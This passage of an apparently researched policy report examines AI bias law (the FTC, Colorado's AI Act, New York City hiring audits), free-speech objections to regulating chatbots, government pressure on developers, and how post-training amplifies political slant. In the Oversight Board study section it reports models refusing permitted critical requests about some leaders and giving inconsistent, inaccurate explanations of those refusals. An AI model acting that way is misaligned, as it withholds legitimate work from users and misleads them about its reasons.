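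This gives a workable boundary for an audit requirement. A model produces speech when it explains the arguments about voter ID, but the same model takes part in a hiring decision when it ranks résumés. The bicycle advice is harder to classify. It answers a question, but it would cost some sellers money because of their names, and there is no employer or lender the law could hold responsible.

Federal agencies have been retreating from disparate impact even where it clearly concerns conduct. In April 2025 Trump ordered them to give such cases low priority. The FTC concluded in an August 2026 statement that it had never had authority to bring them under either Section 5 or the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that the doctrine remains part of Title VII, the main federal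 law against job discrimination, and that only Congress can repeal it.

Private lawsuits can therefore continue. The ACLU cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man sued the software company after employers using its screening tools rejected him for more than one hundred jobs. A federal court in California allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed. NCLC adds that the credit law's rules encourage lenders to test their own systems, and fears that the FTC's proposal would make companies nervous about doing so.

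The public seems to support testing. NCLC cites a poll in which 75% of people supported making companies prove that the AI they use for housing, loan and employment decisions does not discriminate. The poll may overstate support, however, because an advocacy group, the Leadership Conference, commissioned it, and few people would tell a pollster that they favour discrimination.

### Colorado's two laws

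In 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad US state law on algorithmic discrimination. It covered "high-risk" systems, which help make important decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. Developers and organisations using these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact. Organisations using the systems also had to run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' effects every year. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

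Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to challenge Colorado's AI Act. It argued that an AI model is a form of protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case, but based its argument on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. According to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), the department claimed that the law forced developers to discriminate, because they could avoid unintended disparities only by taking race and sex into account, and that it allowed discrimination that promotes diversity.

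The claim about forced discrimination has the same weakness as the FTC's argument, because a developer can often reduce a disparity by correcting bad labels or choosing a better model, without giving anyone extra points for race. The claim about diversity rests on an actual exemption. The Justice Department (2026) describes it as a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms designed to advance diversity or "redress historic discrimination". The law's wording is narrower, exempting the use of a system solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants for those purposes, not to choose among the people in the pool. Even so, the exemption treats one kind of discrimination more leniently than another, which gave the department its best argument.

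The courts have not settled either claim. Enforcement stopped on 27 April, but accounts differ on how. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) attributes the halt to a temporary restraining order, whereas Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general confirmed he would not enforce the law that summer. PPC Land describes an order that also covers any law amending the original and lasts until the state has written its rules and the court has ruled on the constitutional challenge.

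Colorado's legislature then replaced the law. The new bill passed the state House 57 to 6, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), still focuses on important decisions about people and still sets separate duties for developers and for the organisations that use their systems. Developers must tell those organisations what a system is for, the kinds of data they trained it on and its known limitations and risks. An organisation must tell people beforehand that it uses such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain it, and the system's part in it, within 30 days. The person can then have false information corrected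 and ask for a human review, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the power to overturn the decision and may not simply defer to the system.

Colorado's replacement law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes the change as a move from broad governance to notice, record-keeping and human review. From a civil-rights point of view, this is a large loss. In the hiring example, a rejected applicant from group B could learn that a model had scored her and correct a wrong date in her work history, but she could not learn that the model selects 35 people from her group for every 50 from the other, because no single file contains that fact. The disclosure duty also covers only risks that developers know of, so a developer that never compares the groups has less to disclose.

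The new law keeps some of the pressure on companies. It voids contract terms that would make one company cover another's liability for that other company's own discrimination, so the seller of a biased tool can't pass that risk to its customers (Holland & Knight, 2026). The FTC still sees a risk of distorted answers, and says in a footnote to its proposal that the revised law "poses many of the same concerns".

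That objection is weak for ordinary chatbots. Colorado's new law exempts systems that answer questions or generate content in natural language, as long as they aren't marketed or intended for important decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. It also excludes search, advertising and content moderation. The law therefore doesn't cover a chatbot's answer about voter ID or, in most cases, its answer about the Nazi-era army. It may still affect what a hiring tool does, but it's hard to see how it would push a developer to falsify answers to factual questions.

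### What New York City's audits achieved

New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, under Local Law 144. Farahany, a law professor, explains that an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for disparate impact within the past year. The employer must also publish the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Farahany thinks such an audit would, in theory, have caught the bias against women in the résumé tool that Amazon abandoned.

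In practice, few employers have published anything. In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only employers that use tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools do.

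Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. Weak enforcement made that decision easier. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

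Better enforcement would produce more audits, but the law requires them to measure only part of the problem. Auditors compare how often a tool selects members of each group or gives them high scores, and the law sets no ratio that a tool must reach. In the hiring example, the published figure would be 0.70 whether the model had found every qualified person or missed ten of them. To distinguish those cases, an audit would also have to compare error rates, using evidence of who could do the job that is independent of the employer's past decisions. Collecting that evidence costs far more than calculating a ratio, and an employer may not want to know the error rates.

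## The case that government control is the greater censorship risk

Deception cases and bias audits both need an official to decide whether a company's model is acceptable. The official can compare selection rates if the model ranks job applicants, but has to judge the explanation itself if the model explains voter ID laws. Some civil-liberties groups think that kind of judgment by an official is more dangerous than any slant a company might introduce. A government can put pressure on all chatbots at once, whereas a company controls only its own.

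Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Comments* (2026) on the FTC's proposal make this case most fully.

### Why there is no untuned model to restore

The three groups object to the FTC's description of AI models as systems that distil all human knowledge. Training data includes only some of what people write, and in the strict technical sense a model is accurate if its predictions match that data. By this measure, a model that repeats a common myth can be perfectly accurate.

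The groups accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for some systems. Doctors can check a program's readings of medical scans against confirmed diagnoses. Accuracy is a vaguer idea for a system that assesses job applications, and the groups consider it incoherent for a chatbot's behaviour as a whole. A sentence about the Indiana ruling can be true or false, but the question of whether voter ID laws are fair has no single correct answer, just as a search has no single correct list of results. Selecting raters more carefully wouldn't solve this. The groups quote David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who argue that even a representative cross-section of society would probably pass on the norms and biases of its time.

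This is a good argument against ordering a company to restore some earlier, unbiased version of its model. It is weaker against the FTC's proposal, which would let a company tune its model as it liked if it told users. The groups also accept that ordinary deception law may apply when a company advertises one thing and secretly builds another. If a developer trained its chatbot to deny that the Indiana ruling exists, the answer would be false whatever the baseline. The disagreement is harder to resolve when every sentence in an answer is true.

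### Who would decide what is accurate

The groups argue that enforcing an official standard of accuracy inevitably means judging viewpoints, because officials must examine what the model said. Even a neutral official, they say, would stop developers from building chatbots around their own views. They also doubt that the FTC is trying to be neutral, because its examples of distortion all involve left-wing aims. A later commission could use the same power against answers about climate science or vaccine safety, and the groups would oppose that too.

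They give two examples of official error. The White House has said that Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official, "falsely and baselessly denied" that the 2020 election was rigged. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now says the claim that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, although a World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 primary studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. A federal official could accuse a chatbot of distortion for correctly repeating the committee's conclusion.

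The examples show that a government can be wrong even about well-established facts, where an accuracy standard ought to work best. They don't show that the FTC would bring such a case, and a company could challenge one in court.

The groups think Trump's order on "woke AI" may be lawful when an agency chooses a model for its own use, because the government can decide what speech it adopts. But they consider it viewpoint discrimination to use consumer law to apply the same preferences to the private market.

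### What the Supreme Court decided in *Moody v. NetChoice*

The groups rely heavily on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove, rank or label their users' posts. The Texas law barred platforms from doing so based on a post's viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws. One federal appeals court kept Florida's restrictions on hold, while another sided with Texas and held that content moderation is not speech.

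The Supreme Court set aside both decisions without striking down either law. NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole, but the lower courts had focused on the main feeds. They had not established what else the laws applied to, such as direct messages, or how many of those applications were unconstitutional.

The justices nevertheless explained where the Texas ruling had gone wrong. A platform that selects and ranks posts for its main feed creates its own expressive product, even if it excludes only a few posts. Texas wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints, but a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". AEI's *The Supreme Court's Rebuke of Government Manipulation of the Marketplace of Ideas* quotes the opinion's best-known line, Justice Elena Kagan's statement that it is not the government's job "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased".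 Five of the nine justices backed the whole opinion.

In the three groups' view, a developer exercises the same kind of judgment when it chooses training documents, sets aims and writes instructions. The parallel isn't exact, because a feed arranges posts that people wrote, whereas a chatbot writes new sentences that nobody at the company chose. This difference could strengthen the developer's claim, since the developer produces the speech instead of hosting it, or weaken the claim, since no person picked the words. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, raised the second possibility in a separate opinion. She asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it lets an AI tool determine what counts as hateful.

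The groups point to video games, which have full protection even though what appears on the screen depends on the player. Their argument is most convincing for written rules and system prompts, which people at the company chose, and less convincing for a slant that came unintentionally from raters' habits. However, an order to remove an accidental slant would still be an order about what the chatbot may say.

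Users also have rights here. The groups cite cases that protect people's right to receive information, including material the government believes is false. Pressure on a developer therefore also affects the people who want the answers.

### Newspapers, shopping centres and tools

The comparison with newspapers has a precedent in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). The Supreme Court found that Florida interfered with editorial control by requiring newspapers to let political candidates reply to critical coverage. The groups stress that the Court ruled this way despite the argument that a few owners had come to monopolise public debate. That weakens the argument that chatbots need special rules because only a few companies supply most of them.

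The Congressional Research Service describes a precedent on the other side, in which the Supreme Court let a state require a shopping centre to admit high school students who were handing out pamphlets. A shopping centre has no message of its own for the pamphlets to interfere with. In *Moody*, the Court confirmed that the protection applies only when the business is engaged in its own expression and the order would alter that expression.

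OpenAI and Anthropic both want their chatbots to avoid taking political sides, which makes it harder for them to present the answers as the company's message. But they still decide what counts as neutral and which facts a fair answer needs. A newspaper that promises impartial news makes similar decisions and still keeps its free speech rights.

A more serious objection is that people use chatbots as tools. Szóka and colleagues, writing for the think tank TechFreedom, quote the FTC's statement that companies market AI systems as "problem-solving tools". A manufacturer that sold tape measures with inches marked too short couldn't defend them as free speech. The three groups reply that books, films and video games are products too, and that the FTC can police a company's billing, data practices and marketing claims, but not the content of an expressive product.

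Both comparisons seem right for some uses. Someone who asks a chatbot to add up invoices is using it much like a tape measure, while someone who asks whether voter ID laws are fair is using it more like a newspaper. The same product does both, so a rule that treats it entirely as one or the other will be wrong for some of its uses.

Past cases about books suggest a workable line between regulating a product's marketing and regulating its content. Szóka and colleagues describe a 1967 case in which the FTC challenged Rodale Press for advertising that readers of its health encyclopedia would be able to prevent most diseases, but did not challenge the book's text. In a 2020 ruling on *FTC v. Agora Financial*, a federal court found two claims in the marketing of a diabetes guide that the FTC could act on: that the programme had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of it did, and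 that science had proved it could reverse diabetes in 28 days. The court declined to judge the guide's medical theories.

By this standard, the FTC could act against a company that falsely advertised its chatbot's accuracy at arithmetic. It could also act if a chatbot recommended products because of a hidden payment, a practice Szóka and colleagues accept may be deceptive. The FTC would struggle to enforce xAI's promise of a "truth-seeking" companion, because the agency would first have to decide what was true.

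### Leaving it to users and existing law

Some opponents of the FTC's plan would go further and leave most political slant to the market. Szóka and colleagues argue that no one is locked into a chatbot, since people can put the same question to several and even ask one to assess another's slant. In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, from a free-market think tank, Purnell and Thierer (2026) add that published tests already help users choose. They cite a June 2026 Washington Post test of chatbots' political bias and compare such tests to reviews that tell people about a video game's politics before they buy it.

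The video game comparison is weaker here than it was for *Moody*. Players know that a designer invented the world they are exploring, and few use it to decide how to vote. Purnell and Thierer's argument about enforcement is stronger. They warn that the FTC would have to decide whether a company's stated ideology matched its source code and its chatbot's answers. This would be even harder in practice because most of a trained slant would be in the numerical weights that a model learns, which nobody can read as they would read code.

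Szóka and colleagues also object to a purchasing rule that the government proposed in June 2026, which would require federal contractors to commit to supplying a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". If the FTC treated that commitment as an advertising claim, the government would be enforcing a promise that it had required the company to make. They argue that the FTC could not presume that such a statement matters to consumers, because that presumption applies only when a company has chosen to advertise the claim.

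The market position still leaves the government a large role. Szóka and colleagues would keep competition law and ordinary consumer protection, which already apply to publishers' business practices. Purnell and Thierer want Congress to replace the growing number of state AI rules with a national framework. They count more than 1,800 pending AI-related bills nationwide, mostly in the states, and argue that a large state's rules can become national because a company can't build fifty versions of a model. States would keep their general laws against fraud.

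The FTC's critics disagree about whether Colorado has tried to force ideology into AI systems. Purnell and Thierer agree with the agency that it has. The three civil-liberties groups reject that description of Colorado's current law, which requires documentation and notices, and they defend audits as a way to find hidden errors. Depending on how Congress wrote it, a national framework could remove fairness rules that these groups want to keep.

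Competition does less to correct political slant, because users can rarely see it in a single answer. Published tests help if someone runs them often and users read them, but they don't help people who don't know which model a product uses.

### Which leaders models will criticise

Government influence can also reach a chatbot without the involvement of any American agency. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether ten models reflect foreign laws against criticising rulers. The Board reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. Meta funded the Board through an independent trust, and one of the models tested was Meta's.

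In March 2026, the researchers queried models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in English from an Australian internet address. The questions concerned five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, they named a leader, an office, a governing institution and the government as a whole. They repeated each prompt five times and collected 13,524 responses.

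Two of the seven prompts asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. For both groups, they refused 41% of requests for opinions and more than 90% of requests involving violence.

The difference is clearest for named leaders. The table shows how many of five requested flyers two of the models produced.

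| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, US | 5 | 5 |
| King Charles III, UK | 5 | 5 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 4 | 5 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 3 | 5 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 1 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 1 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 0 | 4 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 0 | 0 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 0 | 0 |

The models sometimes explained their refusals by citing rules that they didn't follow elsewhere. Claude refused to make a protest flyer about Erdoğan and told the researchers that it could not make protest flyers against world leaders "regardless of country", yet it wrote every flyer about Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which doesn't bind a user in Australia. The Oversight Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, so these explanations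 don't show why the models refused.

One innocent explanation is concern for the user's safety. The flyer prompt began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably have treated the user as someone about to hand out flyers in Riyadh. The prompt didn't describe a demonstrator in Brisbane, as in the Board's example. Models generally refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. When they advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57% of their rationales mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries.

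Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. Safety doesn't explain this, because people in Taiwan can criticise the government freely. The model may have learned to treat anything connected to a dispute with China as sensitive, but the researchers examined only its answers, so they can't tell whether that is the reason.

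The researchers queried the models directly, with the hosting services' content filters switched off, so users of the companies' own apps may get different results. The report's text and one of its tables give different refusal rates for individual Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek models, so the overall totals are safer to use. Most of the models now have successors. Even so, a gap of 14% to 34% is large, and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material, so a developer can evidently build a model without such a gap.

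In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) contrasts this evidence, which points to a real problem, with the FTC's premise, which he calls speculative. That is fair as far as the evidence goes, but the study shows models reproducing the effects of repressive laws with no sign that any government asked for this. Such an accidental restriction would give developers a reason to test their models, but it gives little support to the view that governments are mainly to blame.

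Governments may also influence chatbots through training data. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a *Nature* study by scholars at American universities. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on the definition. The researchers concluded that text influenced by governments can shape American models, but they found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots.

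### China's rules and Chinese models

China's government regulates chatbots' answers directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

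A 2024 technical standard from China's national cybersecurity standards committee requires companies to test their models with two banks of questions, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first bank and no more than 5% of the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. A company therefore can't comply just by blocking every question about politics, and its model also has to give acceptable answers.

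DeepSeek's models fit that description. When the Oversight Board's researchers asked whether Chinese leaders and institutions were doing a good job, deserved support or should face protests, all 60 answers DeepSeek-V3 gave favoured the leaders and institutions, as did 84% of DeepSeek-R1's 56 answers. Both models always advised against protesting. R1 gave favourable answers about Turkey only 2% of the time, so it was not simply deferring to governments in general.

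The researchers ran these models on Google's cloud service, mostly on servers in the United States, with the service's filters turned off. The favourable answers therefore probably came from the models and not from a filter that DeepSeek operates in China. Products built on such a model may show the same political bias. Each country's result is based on a few dozen answers, but the pattern for China is hard to attribute to chance.

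In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. The figure deserves some caution because the centre works for a rival government and decided what counted as misleading, but it is consistent with the Oversight Board's results.

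China is the clearest example of what critics of official truth standards fear, although it is an extreme one. The FTC's proposal does not list required beliefs, and American companies can challenge the agency in court. Chinese companies have no comparable protection from their government.

### Pressure without a law

American officials can influence chatbots without passing any law. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after the Media Research Center, a conservative group, asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) complained that three of the chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, had put Trump last and that a fourth had refused to answer. Journalists reported at the time that Copilot was the one that had refused.

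Bailey treated the ranking as a possible breach of Missouri's consumer protection law, because the companies supposedly presented their chatbots as neutral finders of facts. He suggested in the letter that Microsoft might also lose its "safe harbor" over such answers. This federal immunity protects websites from liability for what their users post, and it doesn't depend on political neutrality. Bailey then asked for "voluntary compliance" with a demand for documents, including all records of why the chatbot had ranked Trump unfavourably.

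This is jawboning, in which the official asks for cooperation while reminding the company of powers he could use against it. The underlying complaint was weak because a ranking of presidents on antisemitism is an opinion about how to weigh their words and actions, and a court would struggle to find a false statement of fact in it. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quotes the law professor Genevieve Lakier, who argues that Bailey's authority to enforce consumer law does not allow him to use it to threaten companies into changing how their products describe Trump.

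The main precedent is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). A New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association, and the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the association's free-speech claim to proceed. The three civil-liberties groups also cite *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the Court ruled against a state commission that discouraged the sale of books it disliked. The commission had no power to ban the books, but the threat of legal action was enough to suppress sales.

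Good precedents may not help if companies prefer to avoid a fight. Evelyn Douek, another law professor, told Platformer that winning in court is often not the main purpose of such letters. Officials can use the documents they obtain to embarrass a company and then demand changes. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment or didn't respond to Platformer. The column's author has a partner at Anthropic, which was not one of the four companies that received letters.

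Both parties have faced accusations of jawboning. Missouri had earlier sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts, and Bailey recalled that case in the letter to Microsoft. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government's actions had harmed them. In March 2025 Republicans in Congress demanded documents from 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pushed them to censor AI products.

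The three groups fear that the FTC's proposal will have the same effect as Bailey's letters. An investigation is expensive, and a company that can't tell what is prohibited will avoid anything that might be. They also expect the agency to choose its targets by their politics. Their evidence is that xAI faced no FTC investigation after Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, and that it won a defence contract worth up to $200 million soon afterwards. The contract is poor evidence of favouritism, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI won contracts with the same ceiling, according to Platformer. The lack of an investigation is stronger evidence, because secretly steering Grok would have been close to what the FTC now objects to.

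The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much leverage the government has as a customer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about how the model could be used, not the politics of its answers, though Trump called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke". In November 2026 the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation, though a court in California had earlier found a parallel one to be unconstitutional retaliation.

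Those disputes were public, and private requests are much harder to detect. Asare-Kyei (2026), in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*, describes how the Oversight Board, of which she is a member, tried to find some. The Board sent freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK. It asked whether they had sought users' prompts or chatbots' answers from AI companies, or asked for models to produce or avoid particular facts and opinions.

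Asare-Kyei writes that the agencies declined every request, but twelve told the Board that they had no such information or no relevant policy. India's Election Commission cited commercial confidentiality, and a British government department cited the cost of searching. London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding the information, and the South African department gave no formal response. These replies leave the public unable to check whether governments are hiding anything. They don't prove that any are, since some of the twelve may never have contacted an AI company.

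According to Asare-Kyei, Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for user data they receive, but very little about what those requests involved. OpenAI also publishes its policy on requests to remove or restrict content. The Oversight Board wants companies to disclose government requests that affect a model's answers at any stage, including training, and to tell users when a legal restriction or official pressure has shaped an answer.

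In the United States, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a different remedy, the JAWBONE Act, in June 2026. As the three groups describe it, the bill would recognise AI providers' right to "independent editorial judgment" and allow lawsuits against federal officials who coerce providers into changing what their systems generate. It would not cover a state attorney general such as Bailey.

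## Whether political skew comes from training data or from post-training

Trump's order on "woke AI" and the FTC's proposal both rest on the assumption that somebody chose a chatbot's political slant. If the slant comes from the training data instead, there may be no hidden aim to disclose, and a law about tuning would not cover it. The source of the slant also affects the remedy, because repeating post-training costs developers far less than repeating pre-training.

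Researchers usually investigate the source of political skew by comparing a base model, which has had only pre-training, with the tuned version made from it. Their results seem to conflict. Some studies have found base models nearly neutral and tuned versions clearly biased, while others have found much the same leanings in both.

### How ratings can enlarge a small preference

Post-training could in principle turn a mild skew into a strong one. Suppose raters compare two equally accurate answers about voter ID laws, and 60% prefer the one that opens with the burden on voters to the one that opens with the prevention of fraud.

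The reward model has to turn these choices into scores. Developers usually assume that the scores and the choices are related as follows:

P(a over b) = σ(r_a − r_b)

Here P(a over b) is the probability that a rater prefers a to b, and r_a and r_b are the two answers' scores. The logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), turns any number u into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 between the scores gives 60%.

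The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the ideal result of this training:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

In this formula, y is any possible answer to the prompt, r(y) is its score, and π(y) is the probability that the trained chatbot gives it. The starting model, called the reference model, gives it with probability π_ref(y). The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and exp is the exponential function. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results so that the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1.

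If a and b are the only possible answers, training multiplies the odds of a against b by exp(0.405/β). If the odds start even, β = 1 makes them 1.5 to 1, a 60% chance of a, which matches the raters. With β = 0.1, they become about 58 to 1, so the chatbot opens with the burden on voters about 98% of the time. The table includes two other starting points.

| Starting share of answer a | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
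|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | over 99% |

The formula can't settle whether data or tuning matters more, because the answer depends on β, which sets the strength of the penalty. A strong penalty keeps the trained chatbot close to what it learned earlier, while a weak one lets the raters' mild preference override almost any starting point.

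Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed this effect in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In their simplest example, 51% of raters prefer one answer and there is no penalty. The model then does best by giving the majority's answer every time. A more accurate reward model would not help, because the problem arises even when the scores represent the raters perfectly. The researchers propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety. In tests on two small models, this brought the models' answers 29% and 41% closer to the raters' preferences, by the researchers' own measure.

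### What happens with real ratings

The voter ID example is idealised. There are only two answers, the reward model has learned the exact gap, and training runs until it reaches the optimum. Developers may stop training earlier, which limits the effect. Above all, raters in the example compare answers that differ in their politics, which real raters seldom do.

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tracked four small models from the Llama and Qwen families through post-training. At intervals they asked each model 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

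Training on example answers caused the largest changes, mostly early in the process. One set of examples contained real conversations with an older version of ChatGPT, which tended to stay neutral. Training a Llama model on this set raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained instead on a set in which 67% of the relevant examples took a supportive position. People had compiled both sets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views.

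Training on two popular sets of ratings changed much less. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style, so the choices carried little political information. The shifts were mostly smaller than those from example answers. Bhatia and colleagues call them minimal, which slightly understates them, since one method made supportive answers on climate change 27 points more likely.

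To test whether the ratings or the training method explained this, the researchers generated 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. Standard reinforcement learning still barely moved the Llama model on immigration, because the penalty kept it near its starting point. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts, as the formula predicts.

The result was different with direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on raters' choices without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, derives it from the same formula. Training on pairs of answers that favoured support for immigration made supportive answers 53 points more likely, but training on pairs that favoured opposition, which the model had rarely expressed before, moved it only part of the way towards opposition.

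Liu and colleagues found a similar dependence on the starting point when they tried to undo political preferences they had trained into a model. A second round of training on example answers, split roughly evenly between Democratic and Republican opinions, restored balance however partisan the model had been. But direct preference optimization on an even split left the model close to where it started. To rebalance a strongly partisan model with this method, the researchers needed a clear majority of answers from the other party.

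Example answers are therefore the most likely source of an accidental slant and the easiest place for a developer to correct one, but this conclusion is based on small open models. Companies rarely publish the ratings behind their commercial chatbots, so outsiders can't tell how often raters choose between answers with different politics.

### Reward models bring their own leanings

Pre-training affects even the ratings stage. Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model further on raters' choices, so the reward model starts with associations from pre-training.

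In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible one-word answer. The same developer had trained two of the models on the same ratings. When the question was about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model of these two gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

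Across the ten models, those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual success, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the base models, before any preference training. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference was hard to remove.

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that open reward models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, and that the gap was wider for larger models. The researchers then trained new reward models only on data about which statements are true, after removing the explicitly political content they found. The new models still scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 cases.

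No rater had expressed a political preference in that second experiment. The lean might have come from the base models, or from a pattern in the data that the researchers missed. The result is poor evidence that left-leaning statements are true more often, because the model was trained on unrelated facts. Whatever the cause, a politically balanced group of raters might not produce a balanced reward model.

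### Seven models and their home regions

The strongest evidence that political skew comes from post-training concerns international politics. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of seven models, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. The models were given short scenarios in which two countries clash and had to choose which country had acted more justifiably. In one scenario, a country shoots down another country's military aircraft after it enters its airspace.

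The researchers used 28 pairs of countries and asked the questions in English, French and Chinese. They swapped the order of the countries and included scenarios with the roles reversed, so that a model couldn't appear biased just because it tended to pick the first name or blame the intruder. They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably, because a model that really favours China should then change its answer. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios passed this check often enough for the main analysis.

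After post-training, six of the seven models had shifted towards their developers' home regions. All three Western models had moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models had moved in its favour. The table shows the Chinese models' scores in English, where zero is neutral and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour.

| Model | Developer | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
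| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu AI | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Only Qwen ended up clearly favorable to China, at odds of about 18 to 1. GLM moved a long way but finished slightly below neutral, and it started from an unusual base version that may already have had some tuning.

Seven models are too few to establish a general rule. If each model were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur by chance one time in eight. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives a probability of about 3%.

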